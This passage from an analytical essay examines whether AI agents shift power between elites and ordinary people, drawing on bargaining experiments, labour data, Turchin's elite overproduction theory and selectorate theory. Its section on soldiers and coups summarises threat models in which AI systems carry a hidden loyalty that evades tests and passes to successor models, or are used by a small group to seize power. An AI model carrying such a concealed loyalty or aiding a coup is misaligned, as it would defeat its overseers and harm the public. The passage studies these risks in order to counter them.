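A smaller group of studies found the opposite. Cruces and colleagues mention an experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received business advice from an AI. Revenue and profit didn't change on average, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. In data on more than 160,000 software developers, the gains went mainly to experienced developers.

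*Verified, not generated* (2026) convincingly explains the difference. In the levelling studies, the AI either supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or did the task reliably well. The customer-support assistant, for example, had learned from the conversations of the company's best staff and passed their methods on to novices. The Kenyan entrepreneurs, by contrast, got open-ended suggestions and had to work out which ones to follow. People with good judgement get more out of advice that they have to evaluate themselves.

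Agents make this problem harder in one respect, because they do more between human decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people directed its coding agent, Claude Code. It counted a success as verified only if there was some hard evidence, such as passing software tests. Users who seemed to be novices at the task achieved verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users of intermediate skill and above. When sessions ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices gave up with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of everyone else.

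Knowledge of the problem mattered much more than formal training in programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 per cent of the time and people in other jobs 29 per cent. An accountant who knows what correct books look like can now get an AI agent to write a program that checks them. This helps many skilled non-elites. However, an Anthropic model rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a smooth session may have made the user look more expert than they were.

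Two other studies suggest the same. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), researchers watched 20 professionals analyse data with an agent. The experts broke the job into parts, redirected the agent and questioned its results, while the novices pasted in the task and accepted what came back. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* describes a study of users of Cursor, an AI coding tool. It found that less experienced developers accept more of the suggestions from the older autocomplete tools, but more experienced ones accept more of the code that agents write. This is weaker evidence than the success rates, because developers may be wrong to accept the code.

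Everyone in these studies, including the consultants and patent lawyers, is a non-elite, but the results help show when AI adds to people's power and when it multiplies the power they already have. Agents that can do expert work on their own give more to people who couldn't hire experts than to elites, who always could. If agents instead need an expert to direct and check them, a corporation with a legal department will get more out of each agent than a tenant will, and it can also run more of them.

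### When unequal agents bargain

Bargaining experiments come closer to measuring power over others, because one side's gain is largely the other's loss. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, the buyer's agent had a budget, and both knew the retail price. The baseline was the price reached when DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, acted as both buyer and seller. Weaker models paid between 1 and 2 per cent more than this when they bought from DeepSeek-R1. When they sold to it, the price was 9.5 per cent lower on average, and 14 per cent lower for GPT-3.5, the oldest of them.

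Those figures suggest that a shopper with a weak agent loses little to a company with a strong one, while a small trader selling to a large buyer could lose a lot. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weakest models and small enough to run on a home computer, also agreed to purchases above its user's budget in almost 12 per cent of cases, compared with less than 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Agents with generous budgets bargained less hard and got smaller discounts, which favours poorer users. These models are now old, and the failures may have become rarer.

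Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received 100 dollars to spend. The agents then traded without human approval in four parallel versions of the market. In two versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

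People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Yet participants rated their deals as about equally fair, averaging 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was even. The people who did worse didn't seem to notice, which matters for politics because people rarely organise against a disadvantage they can't see. The study was a pilot with small sums, and its participants worked for the company that sells Opus.

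A more capable model does not always negotiate a better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between agents from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When both models came from the same company, the stronger one did better. A GPT-5-mini buyer got 35 per cent of the surplus (the total profit the two sides had to divide) from a GPT-5.2 seller. When the models swapped roles, the GPT-5.2 buyer got 52 per cent. This pattern did not hold between companies, where Alibaba's highly capable Qwen3-Max was the worst seller of the three leading models.

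Patience had the largest effect in these negotiations. Each agent's instructions stated what share of its payoff remained after each extra round of talks, and the other side knew the figure. In the OpenAI pairings, buyers who kept 90 per cent of their payoff each round took about 67 per cent of the surplus when facing sellers who kept 40 per cent. With the figures reversed, buyers took about 26 per cent. Liang and Xu point out that a company can choose what to tell its agent about patience. But the company can't choose how much it actually loses by waiting. A farmer with ripe strawberries can't wait a month for a better offer the way a supermarket can, and giving both of them the same agent would not change that.

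Elites also tend to control what others ask for, such as loans, permits and jobs. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) examined 1,049 games in which one agent asked for a resource that another controlled, and found that the choice of agent on the controlling side affected the outcome much more than the choice on the requesting side. If that holds outside the laboratory, a landlord may gain more from a more stubborn agent than a tenant gains from a more persuasive one.

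In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), five models bargained with only one side fully informed about the goods. Contrary to what theory predicts, the informed side got the smaller share of the surplus. Large organisations usually know more than the people they deal with, so this weakness in current agents helps non-elites, but developers have an obvious reason to fix it.

Studies also disagree about how much depends on the person giving the instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) had participants write a strategy for an agent that would negotiate over a used Toyota. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained in person, and they depended on who had written the instructions. A better model made little difference. The researchers call this skill "machine fluency" and think it may become a new source of inequality. In Project Deal, by contrast, the model mattered,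 and telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect. Differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. Anthropic's staff gave their instructions for Project Deal in an interview of under ten minutes, while participants in *Agentic Interactions* wrote a full playbook, could test it as often as they liked, and earned more if it worked. Someone who can pay a specialist to write and test the playbook would have an advantage even if everybody used the same model.

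### Access in 2026

Access to AI agents is equal only if ordinary people can use roughly the same agents as the powerful. The best argument that they can comes from open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. In September 2026 these were good but clearly behind the best closed models. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in its strongest setting. The best open-weight score was 46.3, which the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi claimed for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. It is hard to tell from these scores how many months behind the open-weight models are, or how much money someone using one would lose when negotiating with someone who has a better agent.

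People also can't all make equal use of a model that is free to download. Sharp and colleagues argue that once the model is free, the scarce resources are computers to run it on and people who can turn it into a working agent, and large organisations have more of both. Most people will instead rent a model through a company's website or app. This saves them the trouble of running it, but the company can change the model, the price or the rules.

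The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling, and companies offer cheap basic versions to attract users. But better models usually cost more for each unit of text they process, and harder tasks use more text. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access to its new flagship model to subscribers on paid plans and to businesses that build on its models. A subscription may be affordable for one user with one agent, but households can't afford to run a thousand agents all night, as a company can.

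Some AI abilities are not for sale to the general public at any price. OpenAI kept Astra's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, according to the Axios report *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Later that month, Google also restricted initial access to its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. An organisation with full access to such tools could find the holes in its own systems before others did. Releasing the tools to everyone would make access equal, but criminals would get them too, and their easiest victims are people and small firms with no security staff. Because equal access can leave these groups worse off, restricting the tools may be right even though it gives a few organisations a relative gain.

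So in 2026 most people in rich countries could get a capable agent (third row of the table), but who got the best agents and who got many depended on money and selection (second row).

### Conditions under which each side gains

Non-elites gain most from AI agents in tasks where extra skill stops helping much after a certain point. A benefits claim, for example, needs the right form, the right evidence and an argument that meets the legal test. Once a claimant's agent can supply these, a better agent adds little. A benefits agency that used to win because claimants missed deadlines would lose that advantage even if its own agents were far better. Negotiation leaves more room for extra skill to help, but *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) found a similar effect in how people prepare for it. People who had negotiated before prepared better than those who hadn't when neither group used AI,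 but the difference was no longer detectable when both did.

Elites gain most from AI agents in contests where more effort always helps and money can buy it. A company in a lawsuit could have agents search every document its opponent ever published, draft dozens of motions and force the opponent to answer each one. An opponent with one good agent might lose to a company with a hundred average ones. Rules can change how much the extra effort helps. If a tribunal accepts only one ten-page statement from each side, the company loses most of the advantage of having ninety-nine more agents. A consultation that counts submissions favors whoever can generate the most.

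Whether agents strengthen non-elites also depends on who the opponent is. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that richer people's agents may dominate poorer people's, but argues that agents could also sharply reduce online platforms' power over all their users. A platform profits from deciding what people see first. An agent that searches elsewhere and ignores the advertisements would take some of that power away, provided it works for the user and the platform lets it in. If the platform supplies the agent or blocks all others, it keeps its power, even if the agent is convenient for the user.

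The contest formula has so far treated non-elites as one party, but in Mosca's account each member of the majority faces the organised minority alone. Suppose the non-elites' 5 units belong to five people with one unit each, and the elite can bring all 10 of its units to each dispute in turn. At m = 1, the elite gets 10/11, or 91 per cent, every time. If agents helped the five people find each other, agree on terms and act together, the elite's share would fall to 67 per cent without anyone acquiring new resources. That is a larger change than the one produced by giving each side 10 more units. It is also the least tested, because the bargaining experiments described above all set one agent against another and gave weak parties no way to combine.

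Researchers could look for relative gains in disputes that already leave records, such as tenancy cases, insurance claims and tax appeals. They could compare how often individuals beat organisations before and after agents came into common use, and check whether people who paid for better agents did better than those with free ones. This would come close to Dahl's test, but it would miss disputes that nobody brought, for example because a tenant's agent advised her, rightly or wrongly, that she had no case.

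## Displaced professionals and the theory of elite overproduction

Powerful organisations usually fill their top posts from the educated lawyers, officials, engineers and managers just below, who belong to Mosca's second stratum or hope to join it. Casas-Klett expects AI to close this route to the top, but he says little about what the people shut out would do. Peter Turchin, a population biologist who turned to the study of history, argues that ambitious people without positions know how to organise, and so threaten a government more than a much larger number of poor people.

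### Turchin's index of political stress

Structural-demographic theory began with the American sociologist Jack Goldstone, who asked why so many states broke down in the same few decades of the seventeenth century. His explanation, published in 1991, started from population growth. More people competed for the same land and work, so wages fell and rents rose. Landowning families prospered and multiplied until there were too few offices for their sons. Taxes lagged behind prices, so governments could no longer pay their armies or reward their supporters.

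In *Ages of Discord* (2016), Turchin turned this account into equations and applied it to the United States. Wages that lag behind economic growth play much of the role that population growth played in Goldstone's version. Most people's living standards stagnate or fall behind, which Turchin calls popular immiseration. The income they miss out on goes to the top, so there are more rich families, and some of them want political office. More people also get degrees, because a degree looks like the only escape from stagnant wages. Eventually there are far more aspirants than elite positions, and some of those who fail to get one form a counter-elite that leads the discontented majority. If the state is also in debt and widely distrusted, it can't buy off its opponents or rely on anyone to defend it.

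Turchin's index of political stress multiplies three factors:

political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

| Factor | How Turchin calculates it |
|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential | (GDP per head ÷ typical wage) × share of people living in cities × share aged 20 to 29 |
| Elite mobilisation potential | (GDP per head ÷ average elite income) × number of elites and aspirants per government post |
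| State fiscal distress | (public debt ÷ GDP) × level of distrust in the state |

Because the factors are multiplied together, an increase in one raises the score more when the others are already high. A state with no debt would score zero, no matter how angry its people were.

Under the formula, if AI raises GDP by 25 per cent while wages, debt and population stay the same, mass mobilisation potential rises by 25 per cent because wages fall relative to output. But debt falls by 20 per cent relative to GDP, so the two changes cancel (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Whether stress rises then depends on what happens to elites and aspirants.

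### Why Turchin thinks AI is different

In an essay written after the release of ChatGPT, Turchin argues that the political damage a new technology does depends on the social power of those it displaces. His extreme example is horses, which have no social power, so there were no political consequences when engines cut their number in the United States from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960. American men without degrees had a little more social power. Their real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s, and they responded by voting for outsiders such as Donald Trump, but in Turchin's view they lacked the leaders and organisation to do more.

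AI threatens people with advanced degrees, whose skills and connections help them organise. Turchin calls them "elite workers", although most are non-elites by the definition used so far. He says a surplus of such people was the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011, and he worries most about lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. Starting salaries have split into two groups, with about a quarter of new law graduates earning around $190,000, about half earning around $60,000, and almost nobody in between. Many in the lower group also owe $160,000 or more for their studies. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work, and expects about a decade of severe instability before societies adapt.

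The 44 per cent is a share of work, and the number of lawyers needed could fall by much less if cheaper legal services attracted more clients. Turchin also supports his focus on lawyers by listing revolutionaries who trained in law, including Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. But lawyers are common among politicians of every kind, including those who suppress revolutions. Better evidence would show that unemployed lawyers are more likely to rebel than employed lawyers or unemployed engineers.

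Timothy Heath, a researcher at the think tank RAND, applies the theory to a more capable future AI in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). He thinks liberal democracies may be especially vulnerable because they are less willing to purge or repress surplus aspirants. These governments could instead give the aspirants jobs, as China does to some extent, but Heath points out that this is expensive and may attract still more aspirants. In Turchin's formula, borrowing to create these posts would reduce the elite factor and raise the fiscal one.

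### Which experts lose

Economic theory suggests that AI could harm some professionals and enrich others, whereas Turchin treats them as a single group that AI will harm. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models an economy in which each person's knowledge is a number between 0 and 1, equal to the share of problems they can solve alone. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt problems, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help when workers get stuck. In a law firm, for example, junior lawyers draft contracts and a partner handles the unusual clauses.

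Each question takes up some of the solver's time, h, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A solver can therefore support n workers with knowledge z:

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

If h is 0.5 and the workers can solve 60 per cent of problems alone, one solver can support five of them. Better workers ask fewer questions, so the best solvers team up with the best workers and use their knowledge on more problems.

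AI adds a large supply of identical agents with a fixed level of knowledge. Ide and Talamàs call the AI basic if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI, and advanced if it knows as much as someone who was a solver. All the agents can answer questions, but only autonomous ones can also attempt problems themselves. The table shows pay calculated from Ide and Talamàs's equations, assuming that knowledge is spread evenly across the population and h is 0.5. A pay of 1 is the value of one solved problem.

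| Person's knowledge | No AI | Basic autonomous AI (0.425) | Advanced autonomous AI (0.85) | Advanced non-autonomous AI (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (beginner) | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 (senior expert) | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 1 (the best) | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

With basic autonomous AI, the best solvers stop helping people and supervise agents instead. Beginners compete with the agents and get help from less able solvers, so their pay falls by a quarter. Some of the better workers become solvers. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of investment banks in which AI took over tasks that had brought junior analysts into contact with senior partners.

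In the model, advanced autonomous AI helps beginners because it can answer difficult questions cheaply. The most knowledgeable people also gain, since their agents rarely need help. The senior expert, who knows exactly as much as the AI, loses 15 per cent, and some of the weaker solvers have to go back to routine work. Anyone who knows as much as an autonomous AI always loses, and only people at the top or bottom of the knowledge scale can gain. As AI improves, the losses therefore move up from junior staff to senior professionals.

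If advanced agents may only answer questions, beginners gain most, because the agents do not compete with them and cost nothing to hire, having no other use. The best solvers earn less than with autonomous AI because the agents compete with them as advisers and cannot do routine work for them. Output is also lower because some agents that could have solved problems sit idle. A government that restricted autonomy would make pay more equal and the economy smaller. The model also explains why weaker workers gained more in most of the experiments with AI assistants described earlier. Those assistants gave advice and left the task to a person.

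These results are hard to fit with Turchin's theory, in which a counter-elite needs discontented followers as well as frustrated leaders. With advanced autonomous AI, professionals lose while people with little knowledge gain, so a displaced lawyer might find few followers. With basic AI, beginners lose while senior professionals have good reason to defend the system. But both results assume that there is always more work than people and agents can do. Ide and Talamàs also examine a case in which there are so many agents that work runs out, and everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. If the AI were advanced, many professionals would lose their jobs along with the whole workforce below them, which is much closer to what Turchin fears.

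The model leaves out most of what elite theory is about. It assumes that firms compete perfectly, everyone can see how much everyone else knows, and nobody gets a job through family connections. Part of the output from autonomous AI goes to the owners of the computers, but the model doesn't specify who they are.

### Employment evidence to autumn 2026

The evidence that AI is already reducing opportunities is strongest for people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths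 of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent.

Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and the economy as a whole showed no sign of widespread job losses. Firms were hiring fewer young people but were no more likely to lose the ones they already employed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where they mostly use it to help with a task.

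Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the fifths most and least exposed to AI fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. That might mean something other than AI has hurt graduate jobs, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. The exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, and part of their fall since 2020 reversed that growth. But they were back to their earlier relative position by late 2022 and kept falling.

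The payroll sample also exaggerates the national trend. From 2022 to 2024, it showed a gap of 13 points between the most and least exposed fifths, while a large government survey showed 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. Many would-be elites start at consultancies, banks and media companies, so the decline may be real for them even if it is small nationally.

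Iscenko and Millet (2026) dispute that AI explains an earlier version of the payroll results and suggest alternatives, including the 2022 rise in interest rates. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release and that remote work is a likelier cause than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap hardly changed when they allowed for interest rates or remote work, and that it also appeared in jobs that people can't do from home.

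Unemployment figures are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates look for work. According to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 who were not continuing their studies was 7.3 per cent. In earlier summers it had ranged from 6.3 per cent in 2022 to 7.8 per cent in 2024. It did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added almost two points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had risen for young people both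 with and without degrees, and concluded that AI was unlikely to be the main cause.

Both sets of findings can be true. A graduate who wanted to be a market analyst but works in a café is not counted as working in an exposed occupation or as unemployed. Turchin's theory is about people like her, so underemployment (working in a job that doesn't normally need a degree) measures blocked ambition better than unemployment does. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York figure of 42 per cent underemployment among recent graduates in the second quarter of 2026. The rate has been around 40 per cent or higher for most of the time since 1990, and that has not been enough to cause a revolution.

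AI may have made some professions harder to enter, but nobody has yet shown that it has produced a new mass of frustrated graduates. Fairlie and Wu warn that later graduates could fare worse if firms use AI more intensively. The payroll results resemble the effects Ide and Talamàs describe for basic autonomous AI, which harms beginners and spares senior staff. If that reading is right, the established lawyers and managers who would make the most capable counter-elite have not yet lost anything.

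### Doubts about the index

Turchin has to measure elite overproduction indirectly, because censuses don't record who wants power. One of his indicators is the number of lawyers per head, but that could also rise because companies need more contracts. *Circulation of Elites in an Adaptive Network Model* (2025), a simulation of struggles for power, notes that researchers lack detailed data on how political power is distributed. This problem is more basic, because without those data researchers can hardly tell how many more people want power than hold it.

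The formula also rests partly on Turchin's choices. Because it multiplies the factors, it treats a doubling of debt as being as dangerous as a doubling of aspirants, but he did not estimate this from past revolutions. He also assumes that the number of government posts grows in step with the population. If AI eliminated half the posts, this version of the index would not change until incomes fell or the number of aspirants grew. Anyone using it to study AI would need to count the remaining posts.

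One component of the index, the number of young people, now points towards less instability. When a reader of his essay objected that the United States had too few young people for a revolution, Turchin agreed that the number in the most "dangerous" age group had peaked in the late 2010s and was falling, but said this was not the most important cause of instability. The formula also has no term for ideology. The same reader pointed out that there was no revolutionary story to unite people, and quoted Goldstone's later admission that he had understated how much ideology matters in the early stages of a revolt.

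Turchin's best-known success is his forecast, in a 2010 letter to *Nature*, of a decade of growing instability in the United States and western Europe. He and the historian Andrey Korotayev later reported that demonstrations and riots had increased. Turchin deserves credit for publishing the forecast in advance, but he did not say what kind of unrest to expect or how much, and he relied partly on a supposed fifty-year cycle of American violence that is separate from the index. A single broad forecast can't show that elite overproduction caused the unrest, especially when the decade ended with a pandemic.

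Heath attributes to Turchin and Goldstone the more impressive claim that about 75 per cent of past societies with both popular immiseration and elite overproduction suffered a civil war, revolution or other political collapse. That percentage depends on which societies are included. Historians study the decades before a revolution closely and may overlook a century in which too many clerks competed for too few posts but no collapse followed.

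### Whether displaced professionals could organise

A deeper objection is that AI might take away what makes professionals dangerous. Much of a lawyer's influence comes from her firm, her clients and her colleagues. Mills thought that even the most powerful people would be powerless without their institutions, and an unemployed lawyer has lost hers. She may also be unable to disrupt anything by refusing to work, and other workers could lose that bargaining power too.

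The way jobs are disappearing makes this worse. Workers laid off together when a factory closes know one another and can blame the same owner, but when firms hire fewer beginners, applicants are rejected separately and may blame themselves. Because these applicants never enter the profession, they also don't make the professional contacts that Turchin's argument relies on.

Displaced professionals still have university friends, time, debts and the internet, and AI agents could help them draft leaflets, raise money and find allies. The Arab Spring, one of Turchin's examples, drew on many young graduates who had never had a good job. People who lose an established career would probably be better organisers than people who never started one, but many would probably also have savings and a house to protect. Nobody has tested which effect is larger.

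Researchers could look for an emerging counter-elite before any violence by following people who trained for occupations heavily affected by AI and comparing them with similar graduates in less affected fields. If Turchin is right, the first group should increasingly stand for office, found organisations, lead protests and donate to outsiders, and people without degrees should join the movements they start. If displacement destroys the means to organise, surveys would find just as much anger, but membership of unions and professional bodies would shrink, donations would fall, and the anger would show mainly in votes for candidates whom others had chosen and financed. If most of the displaced instead find other work within a few years and lose interest, both their anger and their political activity would fade.

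The comparison should separate people who lost jobs from people who were never hired, since they may react differently. It should also record who funds the new organisations. If most of the money came from billionaires who already had influence, the movement would be part of a contest between existing elites, even if all its speakers were unemployed professionals.

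## Rulers' and owners' need for other people's cooperation

People who lose their jobs to AI also lose the power to stop work. Strikes, mutinies and tax revolts have often won concessions from elites, because nobody can run an army, a ministry or a factory alone. Several recent works argue that AI agents will free elites from needing this cooperation. If they are right, non-elites could lose power even while everyone has a capable agent and a comfortable income.

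### The argument from dependence

The argument has five premises:

1. Rulers and owners need other people as soldiers, officials, workers, taxpayers and customers.
2. These people can refuse to cooperate, and the risk of refusal makes elites treat them better.
3. AI agents, together with robots, will be able to do what these people do.
4. Elites will replace people with agents, and the agents will not refuse.
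5. Nothing else, such as law or custom, will protect people as well as the need for their cooperation did.

The first four imply that refusal would lose its force. It takes the fifth to conclude that elites would gain power over everyone else.

Refusal works best when many people refuse together, or when those who refuse are hard to replace. Courts can handle one person who won't pay taxes, but a million would overwhelm them. A few dozen air traffic controllers can close an airport by refusing to work, because it takes years to train new ones.

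Two historical examples give the first two premises some support. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) retells one from research on competition between states. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, so mass infantry replaced the chariots, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a similar argument about factories. As more people worked in manufacturing, they became easier to mobilise and harder for autocrats to suppress, which made democracy more likely.

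Elites had other reasons to treat people better, though. Drago and Laine also credit Enlightenment ideas and growing wealth, since most pre-industrial states were too poor to do much for the poor. Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from elites' fear that people would refuse to cooperate, so we can't tell how much of it would be lost without that fear.

### How rewards change when a ruler needs fewer people

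Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), makes the argument more precise. A ruler stays in office by satisfying a "winning coalition", the people whose support he needs. He draws them from a larger pool, the "selectorate". The coalition may be nearly half the voters in a democracy or a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

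Suppose a country of one million people gives its ruler 100 million dollars a year. A programme of clinics and schools would cost 60 million and be worth 100 dollars to every inhabitant. The ruler can satisfy his coalition either by funding the programme or by giving each member 100 dollars in cash.

| People the ruler must satisfy | Cost of the programme | Cost of cash payments | Cheaper choice | What the ruler keeps |
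|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | $60m | $80m | Programme | $40m |
| 100,000 | $60m | $10m | Cash | $90m |
| 1,000 | $60m | $0.1m | Cash | $99.9m |

In the first row, everyone gets clinics, including the 200,000 people whose support the ruler doesn't need. Once the coalition falls below 600,000, paying supporters cash is cheaper than providing clinics, and outsiders get nothing. A rival's offers might force the ruler to pay each supporter more than 100 dollars, but with only 1,000 supporters he could give each of them 20,000 dollars and still keep 80 million. So as the coalition shrinks, its remaining members can grow rich while everyone else becomes worse off.

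Members of a small coalition also have more reason to be loyal. A rival who took power might choose different supporters. If he picked them at random from the whole country, someone who had helped him would have an 80 per cent chance of a place in a coalition of 800,000, but only a 0.1 per cent chance in a coalition of 1,000.

Agents that replaced soldiers and officials would shrink the coalition, but they might also shrink the pool it is drawn from. If only 20 engineers could maintain a ruler's drones and he needed ten of them, each engineer would have an even chance of a job under a rival and could demand a great deal to stay. The same prediction applies to juntas and monarchies, which also recruit from small pools.

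The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed its main statistical tests in 2008 and found that most of the apparent effects of coalition size disappeared once they properly controlled for how democratic each country was. The theory also applies to AI less directly in a democracy, because the law sets how many votes a government needs and AI agents don't change that number. But they could change how many people a leader needs to ignore the vote.

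### Soldiers and coups

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered a special forces unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Anyone who seizes power has so far needed soldiers to obey or at least stay in barracks, officials to keep the government running, and citizens to comply. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a very small group might be able to seize power without this cooperation, even in an established democracy, if advanced AI systems did the necessary work.

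They describe three ways this could happen, only the first of which requires the plotter to hold office already. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that are loyal to him and not to the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that tests fail to find and that the systems pass on when they help train their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers.

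Drago and Laine are less sure that AI would make coups easier. An AI army would help a plotter because fewer people would have to go along with an order. But the army's designers could write into its software who may give which orders, and code may be harder to get around than a custom among officers. They conclude that the overall effect is uncertain.

The most direct remedy is to build agents that refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. Such agents might refuse more dependably than human soldiers, who have carried out many unlawful orders. However, anyone who can retrain the agents can remove the refusal, so the safeguard depends on controlling who can retrain them. A leader might also change the law or install judges who approve whatever he does, and agents that follow the law would then help him.

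Copies of one model also tend to make the same decision. In a human army, some units may refuse orders while others obey, and this uncertainty can deter a plotter. An army of identical agents would probably all refuse or all obey. If the training worked, that would stop a coup more reliably than a few dissenting officers could, but if it had a flaw, no other unit would disobey. A state could reduce this risk by using models from several developers and having different bodies control and audit them, but the army would then be harder to run.

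Officers and ministers also have reason to prevent their own replacement. If a president announced that drones would replace the army in five years, the army would have time to remove him first. He would do better to introduce the drones gradually, presenting them as a way to keep soldiers out of danger, and many soldiers would probably welcome them.

### Officials and the narrow corridor

Officials limit what a government can do by deciding how strictly to apply its rules. Bullock and colleagues give an example of what happens when a machine takes over that decision. Tesla's self-driving software had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal, though police usually let it pass. Because the software made every violation visible, the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall it in 2022. Enforcing rules that strictly against people would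 be oppressive.

Bullock and colleagues borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which liberty survives only while the powers of the state and society roughly balance. A state that becomes too strong turns into a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses its people, while one that becomes too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that can't keep order or protect rights. (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.) The state and society both keep trying to gain power, so staying in the corridor takes continual adjustment, and new technology can push a society out on either side.

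The argument that rulers depend on other people's cooperation bears on the risk of despotism. Bullock and colleagues consider what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, took over officials' jobs. Governments would have a strong case for using it because it would be cheaper, faster and often better. One system might eventually do the work of a whole agency, copying itself as demand rose. Unless its designers deliberately spread control among many people, very few would make the decisions.

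Citizens and companies would have agents too, and could use them to create false identities or set up financial structures too complicated for tax inspectors to follow. Billions of agents might also do more business than any government could monitor. Even a ruler who no longer needed officials might therefore find the population harder to govern. But this would not necessarily help non-elites, because a large company can hide its money better than a bus driver can, and is less likely to need the police or a public hospital.

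Replacing officials with AI could even lead the state to scrutinize the rich more closely. The US tax authority audits many low-income people who claim a particular tax credit, because their returns are simple enough for its old software to check. Bullock and colleagues point out that more capable AI could check the complicated returns of high earners. Whether it would do so depends on who sets the system's priorities, and wealthy taxpayers would certainly lobby to influence them.

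Almost any change seems to fit the corridor theory, a weakness Dahl would have recognised. Whether AI strengthens or weakens the state, the change can be described as society leaving the corridor on one side or the other. The theory would be more informative about AI if someone specified in advance how to measure the power of the state and society, and where the corridor's edges lie.

### Taxpayers and the resource curse

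Governments that get most of their revenue from oil or minerals often neglect their people, which economists call the resource curse. A state that depends on taxes has reason to build schools and roads, because educated people with good transport earn more and pay more tax, but one that sells oil only needs enough roads to get the oil to port. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

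Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to have the same effect everywhere, which they call the intelligence curse. Governments would get their money by taxing AI companies and the firms that use their products. They would have less reason to educate people, because doing so would no longer produce much revenue. Drago and Laine think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and still requires some human workers. AI keeps improving and could eventually run the army and civil service too.

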